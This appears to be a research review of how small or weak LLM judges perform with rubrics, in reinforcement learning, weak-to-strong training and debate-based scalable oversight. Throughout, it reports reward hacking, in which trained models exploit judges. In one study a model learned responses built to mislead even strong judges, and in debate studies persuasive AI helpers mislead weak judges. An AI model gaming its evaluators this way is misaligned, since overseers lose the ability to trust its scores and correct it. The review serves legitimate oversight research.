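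This test favored specific criteria. A model had written the poor answers to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so a judge using a rubric for the right question would easily identify them as poor. A poor answer that covers the right points but gets one wrong would be a harder test.

Dhole also found that writing criteria required a larger model than applying them. A judge with 4 billion parameters checked the criteria one at a time, but models with up to 8 billion often produced badly formatted rubrics, so a 14-billion-parameter model wrote them. When the judge used those rubrics, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with the scores it gave using the physicians' rubrics. The correlation rose to 0.55 when the larger model was first given physicians' rubrics for similar questions.

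### Recognising good writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concerns a quality that is much harder to put into a criterion. Its aim was to find rubrics that would score expert human writing above a model's attempt at the same passage. At first, even strong judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, chose the model's version of a research paper section over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With ordinary model-written rubrics, the model's version won every time.

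Those rubrics mostly listed what the paper contained, so they rewarded sections for trying to summarise the whole paper. The researchers had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics to raise human scores relative to model scores. The revised rubrics favoured careful selection, concision and detail that belonged in the section. On papers the revising model had not seen, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the average model score fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

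Li and colleagues then gave four judges the improved rubrics, which were meant to reveal the difference between human and model writing. On stories and Wikipedia articles, three of the judges scored the human writing higher. The weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, scored the model's writing higher, by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia articles. On paper sections, however, all four judges favoured the human versions by similar amounts, so a weak judge does not fail on every kind of writing.

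The test has no independent ratings. It counts a preference for the model's text as an error because the human texts came from prize-winning authors and highly rated Wikipedia articles. The rubrics were also tuned with a strong judge, so their wording may suit strong judges better. Tuning them for Qwen3.5-27B might have narrowed the difference, though no wording can help a judge that doesn't notice the relevant features of the prose.

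### When a 32B judge is enough

A judge of about the same size did well in another experiment. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 32B model, varying only the judge that applied them. The table shows the trained model's scores on difficult requests, creative writing and Chinese legal problems.

| Judge used in training | Difficult requests | Creative writing | Legal problems |
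|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The 32B judge was as useful as the two larger ones. The researchers had left it little to decide. They first replaced broad questions with narrow ones. For example, "Explain how can I do machine learning trading" became a problem about a trader whose model predicts past prices well but loses money in live trading. The question describes how the trader prepared the data, and the response has to find the mistake. The criterion states that information from the future leaked into the training data, so a judge only has to check whether the response says this.

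A criterion can require "a scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes, or a mention of hydrogen bonding. The first works only if the judge has the scientific knowledge to apply it. Zhang and colleagues measured how well four judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 on both types of criterion. Average kappa was 0.72 for criteria that contained the necessary knowledge and 0.61 for those that did not. The second figure comes from only 59 of the 5,386 judgements, and the comparison did not include the 32B judge.

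The training result is only indirect evidence that the 32B judge's verdicts were accurate, because occasional mistakes can cancel out over a long training run. The judge was good enough for training with these rubrics, but the experiment did not test it without them, so the result doesn't show how much they made up for its size.

A more capable judge may also differ from a weaker one mainly in how strict it is. People checked 100 verdicts from each of five judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 responses and wrongly failed none, while Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. The checkers could see the judges' verdicts and explanations, which may have influenced their assessments.

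### Two analogies from outside judging

Researchers have also tested whether weak models can use a strong model's text in other kinds of work. These tests are only analogies for judging, because the weak model has to produce something rather than assess it.

In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write and improve code for graphics processors. A strong model wrote a plan for changing a program, and a weaker model carried it out. The weaker models produced working code more often with these plans than with their own, and gained most when the strong model came from the same model family. When the researchers replaced the plans with empty text of the same length, performance fell mainly for the weaker models, so the content of the plans had been helping them.

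The planner wrote these plans after seeing the current program and reports from compiling and running it, so they were not advance guidance. When models planned without such reports, their results were worse than with no separate plan. If judging works the same way, a strong model that has seen the response can help a weak judge much more than one that has not, as in RocketEval's test with GPT-4o's analyses.

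*LongGuide*, a paper on learning written guidelines for long-form text, warns that a weaker model may also misread guidelines learned from a stronger one. The advantage of same-family plans in the CUDA experiment is consistent with this concern but could have other causes.

### What separates the cases

Size alone does not explain why some small judges succeeded. Qwen3.5-27B failed on stories, while the older Qwen3-32B, only slightly larger, was good enough to use for training in *QUBRIC*. The criteria in *QUBRIC* mostly named something the response should say, whereas those for stories named a quality the judge had to recognise for itself.

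Finding something in a response is also easier than noticing that it is missing or wrong. A judge can accept a correct figure as soon as it reaches it, but to find a violation it often has to read the whole response and reject passages that almost meet the requirement. Small judges tend to mark requirements as met, so a developer who tests one mainly on good responses will overestimate its accuracy.

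A strong model can therefore make a criterion usable by a smaller judge by replacing a quality with the evidence for it. For example, it can replace "diagnoses the trading problem correctly" with "says that future information leaked into the training data". The cold-bridging passage shows that if guidance describes the evidence too exactly, the judge can reject a good response that puts the point another way. For qualities such as the style of a story, it may be impossible to list the evidence before reading the text.

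## Rubrics in place of reasoning, before and during training

Replacing a judge's reasoning with a written rubric would save the most computation during training, because the judge has to score every response. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each request, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), each training step for an 8B model required 2,048 verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rubrics once, from scientific documents, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B used them to score the responses. The trained model improved on four outside tests of mathematics and science. But GPT-OSS-20B is itself a reasoning model, so the result doesn't show that rubrics can replace reasoning.

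Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, directly tested whether rubrics can replace reasoning. They gave a strong model's rubrics to a small non-reasoning judge, evaluated its verdicts on a fixed set of responses, and then used its scores to train other models.

### One strong model as teacher and yardstick

GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning at length, gave about 164,000 responses to user requests a score from 0 to 9. The researchers treated these scores as correct and used them to fine-tune Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They later used GPT-OSS-120B again to assess the models trained on those judges' scores.

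The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had written out before each score, a process called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the strong model's score and ŝ is the judge's. A judge that was three points off received 1 − 9/81, or 0.89, and one that gave no valid score received −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers properly. Before it, 5% to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

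In the rubric test, GPT-OSS-120B wrote criteria for each request from the request and the general scoring rules, without seeing a response. A non-reasoning Qwen3-14B had these criteria in its prompt both during its own fine-tuning and when it scored responses for training. The weak judge therefore had advance guidance from a strong model, which is missing from most of the experiments on rubrics.

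### Agreement on a fixed test

The table shows how closely the judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 responses, as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Judge | No rubric | Strong model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning, prompted | 41.73 | 60.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning, fine-tuned | 87.82 | 89.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, fine-tuned | 89.34 | Not reported |

The rubrics took the prompted judge about a third of the way to perfect agreement. Fine-tuning it on the strong model's scores, without rubrics, raised its agreement by 46 points, more than twice the gain from the rubrics. After fine-tuning, the rubrics added only two points, probably because the judge had already learned most of the strong model's standards from the scores.

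With both fine-tuning and rubrics, the 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B as closely as the 8B reasoning judge did. The size difference makes the comparison slightly unfair to reasoning, but because of the cost, Liu and colleagues did not train a 14B reasoning judge. The 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, while the 14B judge wrote only a single number. On this test alone, the rubric-guided judge appears able to replace the reasoning judge.

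### What happened in training

The researchers then used the judges' scores to train three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the judge used in training and GPT-OSS-120B scored the models' responses to 1,000 new requests.

Most of the models trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually received that judge's top score of 9, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same models rose and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its score from the judge without doing the task better. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for drifting away from the original model, tried at four strengths, did not prevent it either.

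Giving the 14B judge the strong model's rubrics did not prevent it either. The next table shows the fine-tuned judges' agreement on the fixed test alongside the training results.

| Judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's view of the models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
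| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | Reward hacking, worse than at medium effort |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.34 | High scores |

The rubric-guided judge had the highest agreement in the table but still failed. The 4B judge with distilled reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B less than either 14B judge did, yet models trained on it scored well with GPT-OSS-120B.

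Reasoning alone was not enough. The two judges without distillation learned to reason by reinforcement learning on the scores and never saw the strong model's reasoning. Leaving out distillation lowered the 4B judge's agreement by less than one point, but it changed the outcome of training. The amount of reasoning also mattered. The low-effort judge wrote an average of 43 tokens, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (125,000, against about 165,000), which may explain part of its poor result.

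The contrast likely arises because rubrics and reasoning traces teach different parts of a judgement. A rubric lists what to check in responses to one request. A trace shows how the strong model checked a particular response, including how it dealt with something unexpected, which nobody can write in advance. The judge was trained on more than 100,000 of these traces. The published comparisons don't include a distilled reasoning judge that also had rubrics, so they don't show whether the two would work better together.

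### High scores from a misled judge

The success of the reasoning judges needs a large qualification. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the 8B Llama model trained on the 4B reasoning judge, and all of them were built to mislead a judge rather than do what the user had asked. GPT-OSS-120B gave them high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this strategy.

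The same responses misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark called Arena-Hard. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing there, ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The other two models did not reach that level.

Both kinds of judge could therefore be exploited. Models trained with non-reasoning judges learned to produce responses that worked only on the judge used in training, while at least one model trained with a distilled reasoning judge produced responses that also worked on the strong judge. A judge that has learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B presumably shares many of its weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence that rubrics did not give the weaker judges the strong model's resistance to manipulation, but much weaker evidence that judges with distilled reasoning train more useful models.

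### Why equal agreement can hide unequal resistance

A fixed test measures how often a judge errs on responses that somebody has already collected. Training changes the responses. Suppose a share f of bad responses has some unusual feature, and a judge wrongly passes a share e₁ of the bad responses with the feature and e₀ of those without it. Its overall rate of wrong passes is

f·e₁ + (1 − f)·e₀

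One judge might wrongly pass 5% of bad responses of every kind, while another passes 4% of ordinary bad responses and all bad responses with the feature. If 1% of bad responses have the feature, the second judge's overall rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.04, or just under 5%, so the two judges would score about the same on a fixed test. A set of 738 bad responses would include about seven with the feature. But a model in training is rewarded for every response that passes, so it will tend to produce the feature more often. If the model learns to produce it every time, the second judge will pass all of its bad responses, while the first will still pass 5%.

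Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found real judges that behave like this. A small model trained on school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that had neither a rubric nor an answer key. Before training, three of the judges were almost equally good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, with an 84.4%, 84.2% and 82.9% chance of scoring a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Training then raised the share of wrong answers they accepted by 82%, 67% and 85% of the maximum possible rise. Even so, across 12 pairings of judge and model, judges that were more accurate on the fixed test generally ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

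A judge's weakness can also stay hidden for a long time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. They planted a known bias in a rubric judge by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or a particular layout. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478, and never found it in the other two. Exploitation began latest when the feature was rare in good responses early in training, because learning to do the task well did little to encourage the feature.

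### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the closest confirmation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7B model on medical and scientific questions with automatically generated rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

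Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, is larger and also reasons, so the experiment doesn't show which of these explains its better results.

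The wrong verdicts were execution errors of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers. The judge passed a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The mix of errors was similar for both judges, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. A rubric writer could prevent many errors of the first kind by splitting compound criteria, but the other two kinds depend on how closely the judge reads.

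The rubrics caused problems even when the judge applied them well. On medical questions, the panel preferred the model trained on GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one in 85.8% of cases when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model in 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored about one point higher than the untrained one for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight depended on whether a response included certain content, and only 9% on whether it was true or left certain content out.

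Small judges do best with criteria that name something the response should say, but a model can satisfy those criteria by saying more. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), training a 4B model on medical rubrics with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised the share of responses that reached a 4,000-character cap from 4% to 97%. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty kept responses short without lowering the score.

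The same paper shows that the choice of judge still matters when the rubric is fixed. With five different judges applying identical rubrics, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. *QUBRIC* found that a 32B judge was as useful as larger ones, but its rubrics left the judge unusually little to decide.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model being trained every 20 steps. On difficult medical questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. To counter this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that the model can't always gain by exploiting the same criterion. For the 8B model, this raised the average score from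 Sonnet late in training from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% in science. The science score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when every criterion was kept.

### A small judge that trained a better model

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, however, got better training results from a judge that wrote no reasoning than from a larger one that wrote out its verdicts. The smaller judge was the paper's probe, the small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, applied to a 1.7B Qwen3 model and checking one rubric criterion at a time. After training on its verdicts, a 4B model's score on scientific rubrics, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With the larger judge, an 8B model, the score reached 0.594, and judging took more than ten times as long.

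GPT-4o also supplied the labels for the probe, so its scores alone would be weak evidence. But members of the research team compared 100 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's response in 72. A small non-reasoning judge with rubrics can therefore train a model to write responses that people prefer, at least for one model on one set of questions. Scoring each criterion separately may have helped, whereas the 14B judge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues had to turn a whole rubric into one number.

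Here too the fixed test was a poor guide to training. Probes on larger models matched GPT-4o's labels slightly better but trained worse models.

| Probe | Score on the fixed test | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The reason may be too little variation in the scores rather than manipulation. This kind of training learns from differences between the scores of several responses to the same request, and the larger probes tended to give all of them nearly the same high score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar effect when they replaced true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with marks from 0 to 10. The marks were not consistently more accurate, but they produced fewer ties, and models trained with them did better in 10 of 16 comparisons.

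A developer who wants to train on a cheap judge's scores can't rely on the judge's accuracy before training, but can check it during training without spending much. Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but Yang and colleagues only needed it to grade a sample every 20 steps to see where the two judges' scores diverged. Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign that doesn't require a second judge. They measured how much more likely the model was to write a given response when it could see the rubric than when it could not. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end. A developer can use such checks to decide when to stop training, but a strong judge used this way must not be open to the same manipulation.

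## Weak-to-strong and debate experiments

AI safety researchers study weak judges because they expect that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To test methods of supervision, they use a weak model in place of the person. Some of these experiments train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In others, strong models help a weak judge reach its verdict. This is closer to advance guidance, although the strong models are usually given the answers the judge has to assess.

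### Training a strong model on weak labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked whether a strong model can learn a task from a weaker one that makes mistakes. They worked in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the student score.
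3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

The share of the gap closed adapts the PGR formula to measure how much a strong model helps a weak judge. PGR itself measures help in the opposite direction, so a high PGR is not evidence that a weak judge can use a strong model's rubric.

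The results varied widely between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. The task closest to judging, of the three, was reward modelling, in which the model predicted which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task.

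Changes to the training helped on some tasks. On the language questions, the researchers added a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the labels disagreed. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they trained a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, which worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. The chain did not help with reward modelling.

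A student can outperform its supervisor because it already knows much of the task from its earlier training, and the supervisor's labels mainly show it which task to do. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. A weak judge reading a strong model's guidance is in a worse position because it often lacks the knowledge to notice a mistake. Even capable judges usually follow an incorrect answer key.

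Later research found that students do not always outdo their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), weak models labelled images unlike those they had trained on. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. The gap between the models also matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports that students with 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion.

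Theoretical work gives reasons for these limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in a simplified model of the problem, that a student trained on weak labels does not reach the truth even with unlimited data, because the labels' systematic errors do not cancel out. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's error in terms of the weak model's quality, and warns that training for too long makes the student copy the weak model's mistakes.

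A developer can also try to improve the labels. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two helper models take opposite sides on whether an answer to a science question is correct, and revise their explanations over several rounds. The weak model reads the final explanations before labelling the answer, and the strong student trains on the result. The weak model is acting as a judge, so the method's success depends on whether debate makes weak judges more accurate.

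### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in which two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge could find the truth even if it couldn't work it out alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds, and software marked whether each quotation came from the story.

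The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The table shows the percentage of questions the judges answered correctly.

| Help | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| The story itself | 92.5 | 89 |

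The last figure for people comes from an earlier study. Guessing would score 50%, and the model judges scored close to that without help. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge's score without help and its score with the story.

These judges lacked information, not reasoning ability. GPT-4 Turbo was both a debater and a judge, so as a judge it lacked only access to the story.

Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Judges did best when debaters could only quote the story, less well when they could quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. The debater with the wrong answer could use arguments to explain away the evidence. The quotations, the most useful part of the debate, resembled an answer key in that they gave the judge a fact it could trust and only had to apply.

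### Debates about problems the judge can see

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges that lacked information and judges that lacked ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged. In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could read an article that the answer depended on. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, debaters and judges saw the same text. The last task used questions about images that the judge could also see.

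Debate beat consultancy on all the text tasks. The more demanding comparison is with a judge that simply answers the question without help:

| Judge | Debate when the article is hidden | Debate when nothing is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than no help | Worse than no help |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

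Help therefore worked better where the judge lacked information. But the comparison is not entirely fair to debates about reasoning, because a judge that cannot read the article has more to gain and also receives verified quotations, which have no equivalent in a mathematics problem. Every judge did even better when it could read the article itself.

A good argument may not be enough for a judge to reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic problems in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. This is much like a judge misapplying a good rubric.

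Telling the judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. The researchers suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning displaced the better reasoning it had just read.

### A critic that finds the error

Newer models have produced larger gains even with nothing hidden. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic read the solution and chose whether to agree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

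The table compares this with consultancy in which the solver defended its solution without a critic. The gain is in points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debating model | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
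| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The range in the first row reflects two versions of the judge's prompt. The last two differences could easily be due to chance.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained 14 points. A critic can help such a judge because some errors are hard to find but easy to check. For example, the critic can show that a program is wrong by naming an input on which it fails, and the judge can then trace the program on that input without solving the problem.

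Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held for the two smallest judges, which debate did not help. Without a critic, GPT-OSS-20B did some checking itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, the share fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Both conditions were missing in the only two failures, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

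Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. Adding a second model to defend the solution did not help, at least on the programming problems. A single criticism may therefore be enough, but the strong model must write a new one for every response.

### Small judges can lose accuracy

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

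| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why they started below the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not help them (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

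The large models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Gemma-3-4B had more, but the debate lowered its accuracy to the level of guessing. The other two small models also became less accurate, but the drops could be due to chance.

Like Khan and colleagues' judges, the people in this experiment lacked information, but they ended up far less accurate. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that these debaters could not show the judge verified quotations. Missing facts may be easier to make up for than weak reasoning, but only if the judge can trust the facts supplied.

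Weak judges may do better with a less combative format than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two strong models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average, while two stronger tiers of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of strong models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

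The gap in ability between judge and debater also limits debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the models' abilities, using Elo ratings like those in chess. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of models in which each one, once trusted, oversees a stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, the chance of success was 51.7% for debate and at most 13.5% for three other forms of oversight. All four percentages fell further for stronger systems.

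### Advance guidance compared with debate

Debaters have the great advantage of knowing what the judge has to assess. In the experiments with two candidate answers, they knew both, much like having read both responses in a pairwise comparison. GPT-4o had the same advantage when it analysed responses for small judges. A strong model writing in advance has not seen the program being judged, so it cannot name an input that makes that program fail. It can list inputs on which wrong programs often fail, but this works only for errors it foresees.

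A judge can question a debater but not a rubric, though this difference seems to matter surprisingly little. In the hidden-story experiment, people were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and model judges were less accurate when they could. Elasky and colleagues also saw no significant benefit from questioning in preliminary trials.

Letting the strong models answer each other may help more, at least in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model with a deliberately weakened judge. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable when it read a criticism as well as the solution, and most reliable when it also read the solver's reply. When the judge read replies, the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and no replies. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they tested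 verdicts on fixed solutions, whereas a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

Debate offers the most protection when a helper is wrong. Kenton and colleagues let a strong model choose which answer to defend, then compared how a judge responded with and without an opponent arguing against it. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the strong model chose correctly 84% of the time. Without an opponent, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led the judge to catch many more of the model's errors, but also to reject its correct answers somewhat more often.

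Making the helpers more persuasive widened this difference. Khan and colleagues generated several versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate in debates, where both sides improved, but less accurate in consultancy, where the selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending correct ones. Further training may also lead debaters to rely more on evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters drew more on the text as they grew stronger.

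People can be misled in a similar way. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own view, models arguing with them were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. People already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. A weak judge facing a problem it cannot solve is probably more like the unconfident people, although the study did not test model judges.

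Advance guidance resembles consultancy in that the judge reads only one side. If the answer key is wrong, the prompt contains no argument against it. However, a model that writes guidance before the response exists cannot tailor a misleading argument to that response. It could still write criteria that favour bad responses of a certain kind.

The guidance is also the same for every response, so a developer can check it once before use. A second strong model could criticise each answer key or rubric, and a person could review the cases where the two models disagree. This would give advance guidance some of the protection of debate without a strong-model call for every response. The debate experiments did not test this arrangement, and two models that share a mistaken belief would not catch the error.

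### Judging newer models' responses

A rubric written today may be used to judge responses from models that do not exist yet. Trained judges face a similar challenge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided models into an older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges on responses from one group and tested them on responses from both.

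The table shows the scores of a judge built on Mistral-24B, trained on examples of good and bad judgements and tested on problems it had not seen. As in JudgeBench, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response by the same model in both orders. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Training of the judge | Older models' responses | Newer models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 38.0 |
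| On older models' responses | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| On newer models' responses | 66.3 | 69.7 |

The judge trained on older responses scored 3.2 points lower on newer ones. Across three base models and three training methods, this drop ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on newer responses instead raised the score on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Outdated training explains only part of the drop, because the untrained judge also scored 2.7 points lower on newer responses. The other two untrained judges scored 3.0 and 4.7 points lower. Newer models' errors are apparently harder for all of these judges to recognise. The gain from retraining therefore measures the harm from outdated training better than the drop does. Both effects were smaller on multiple-choice questions that depended more on knowledge.

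Judges' performance often dropped more on new questions than on new responses. In mathematics, judges scored up to 10.2 points lower on problems that had not appeared in their training, even when the responses came from the same models. Writing guidance separately for each task should reduce this problem, because every new question gets its own answer key or checklist.

Singh and colleagues did not test written guidance, but some kinds should stay useful longer than others. A correct answer key stays correct whichever model wrote the response. Checklists of expected errors and criteria based on sample responses become less useful as models' errors change. A marking scheme may also work less well if newer models solve problems in ways its writer did not consider.

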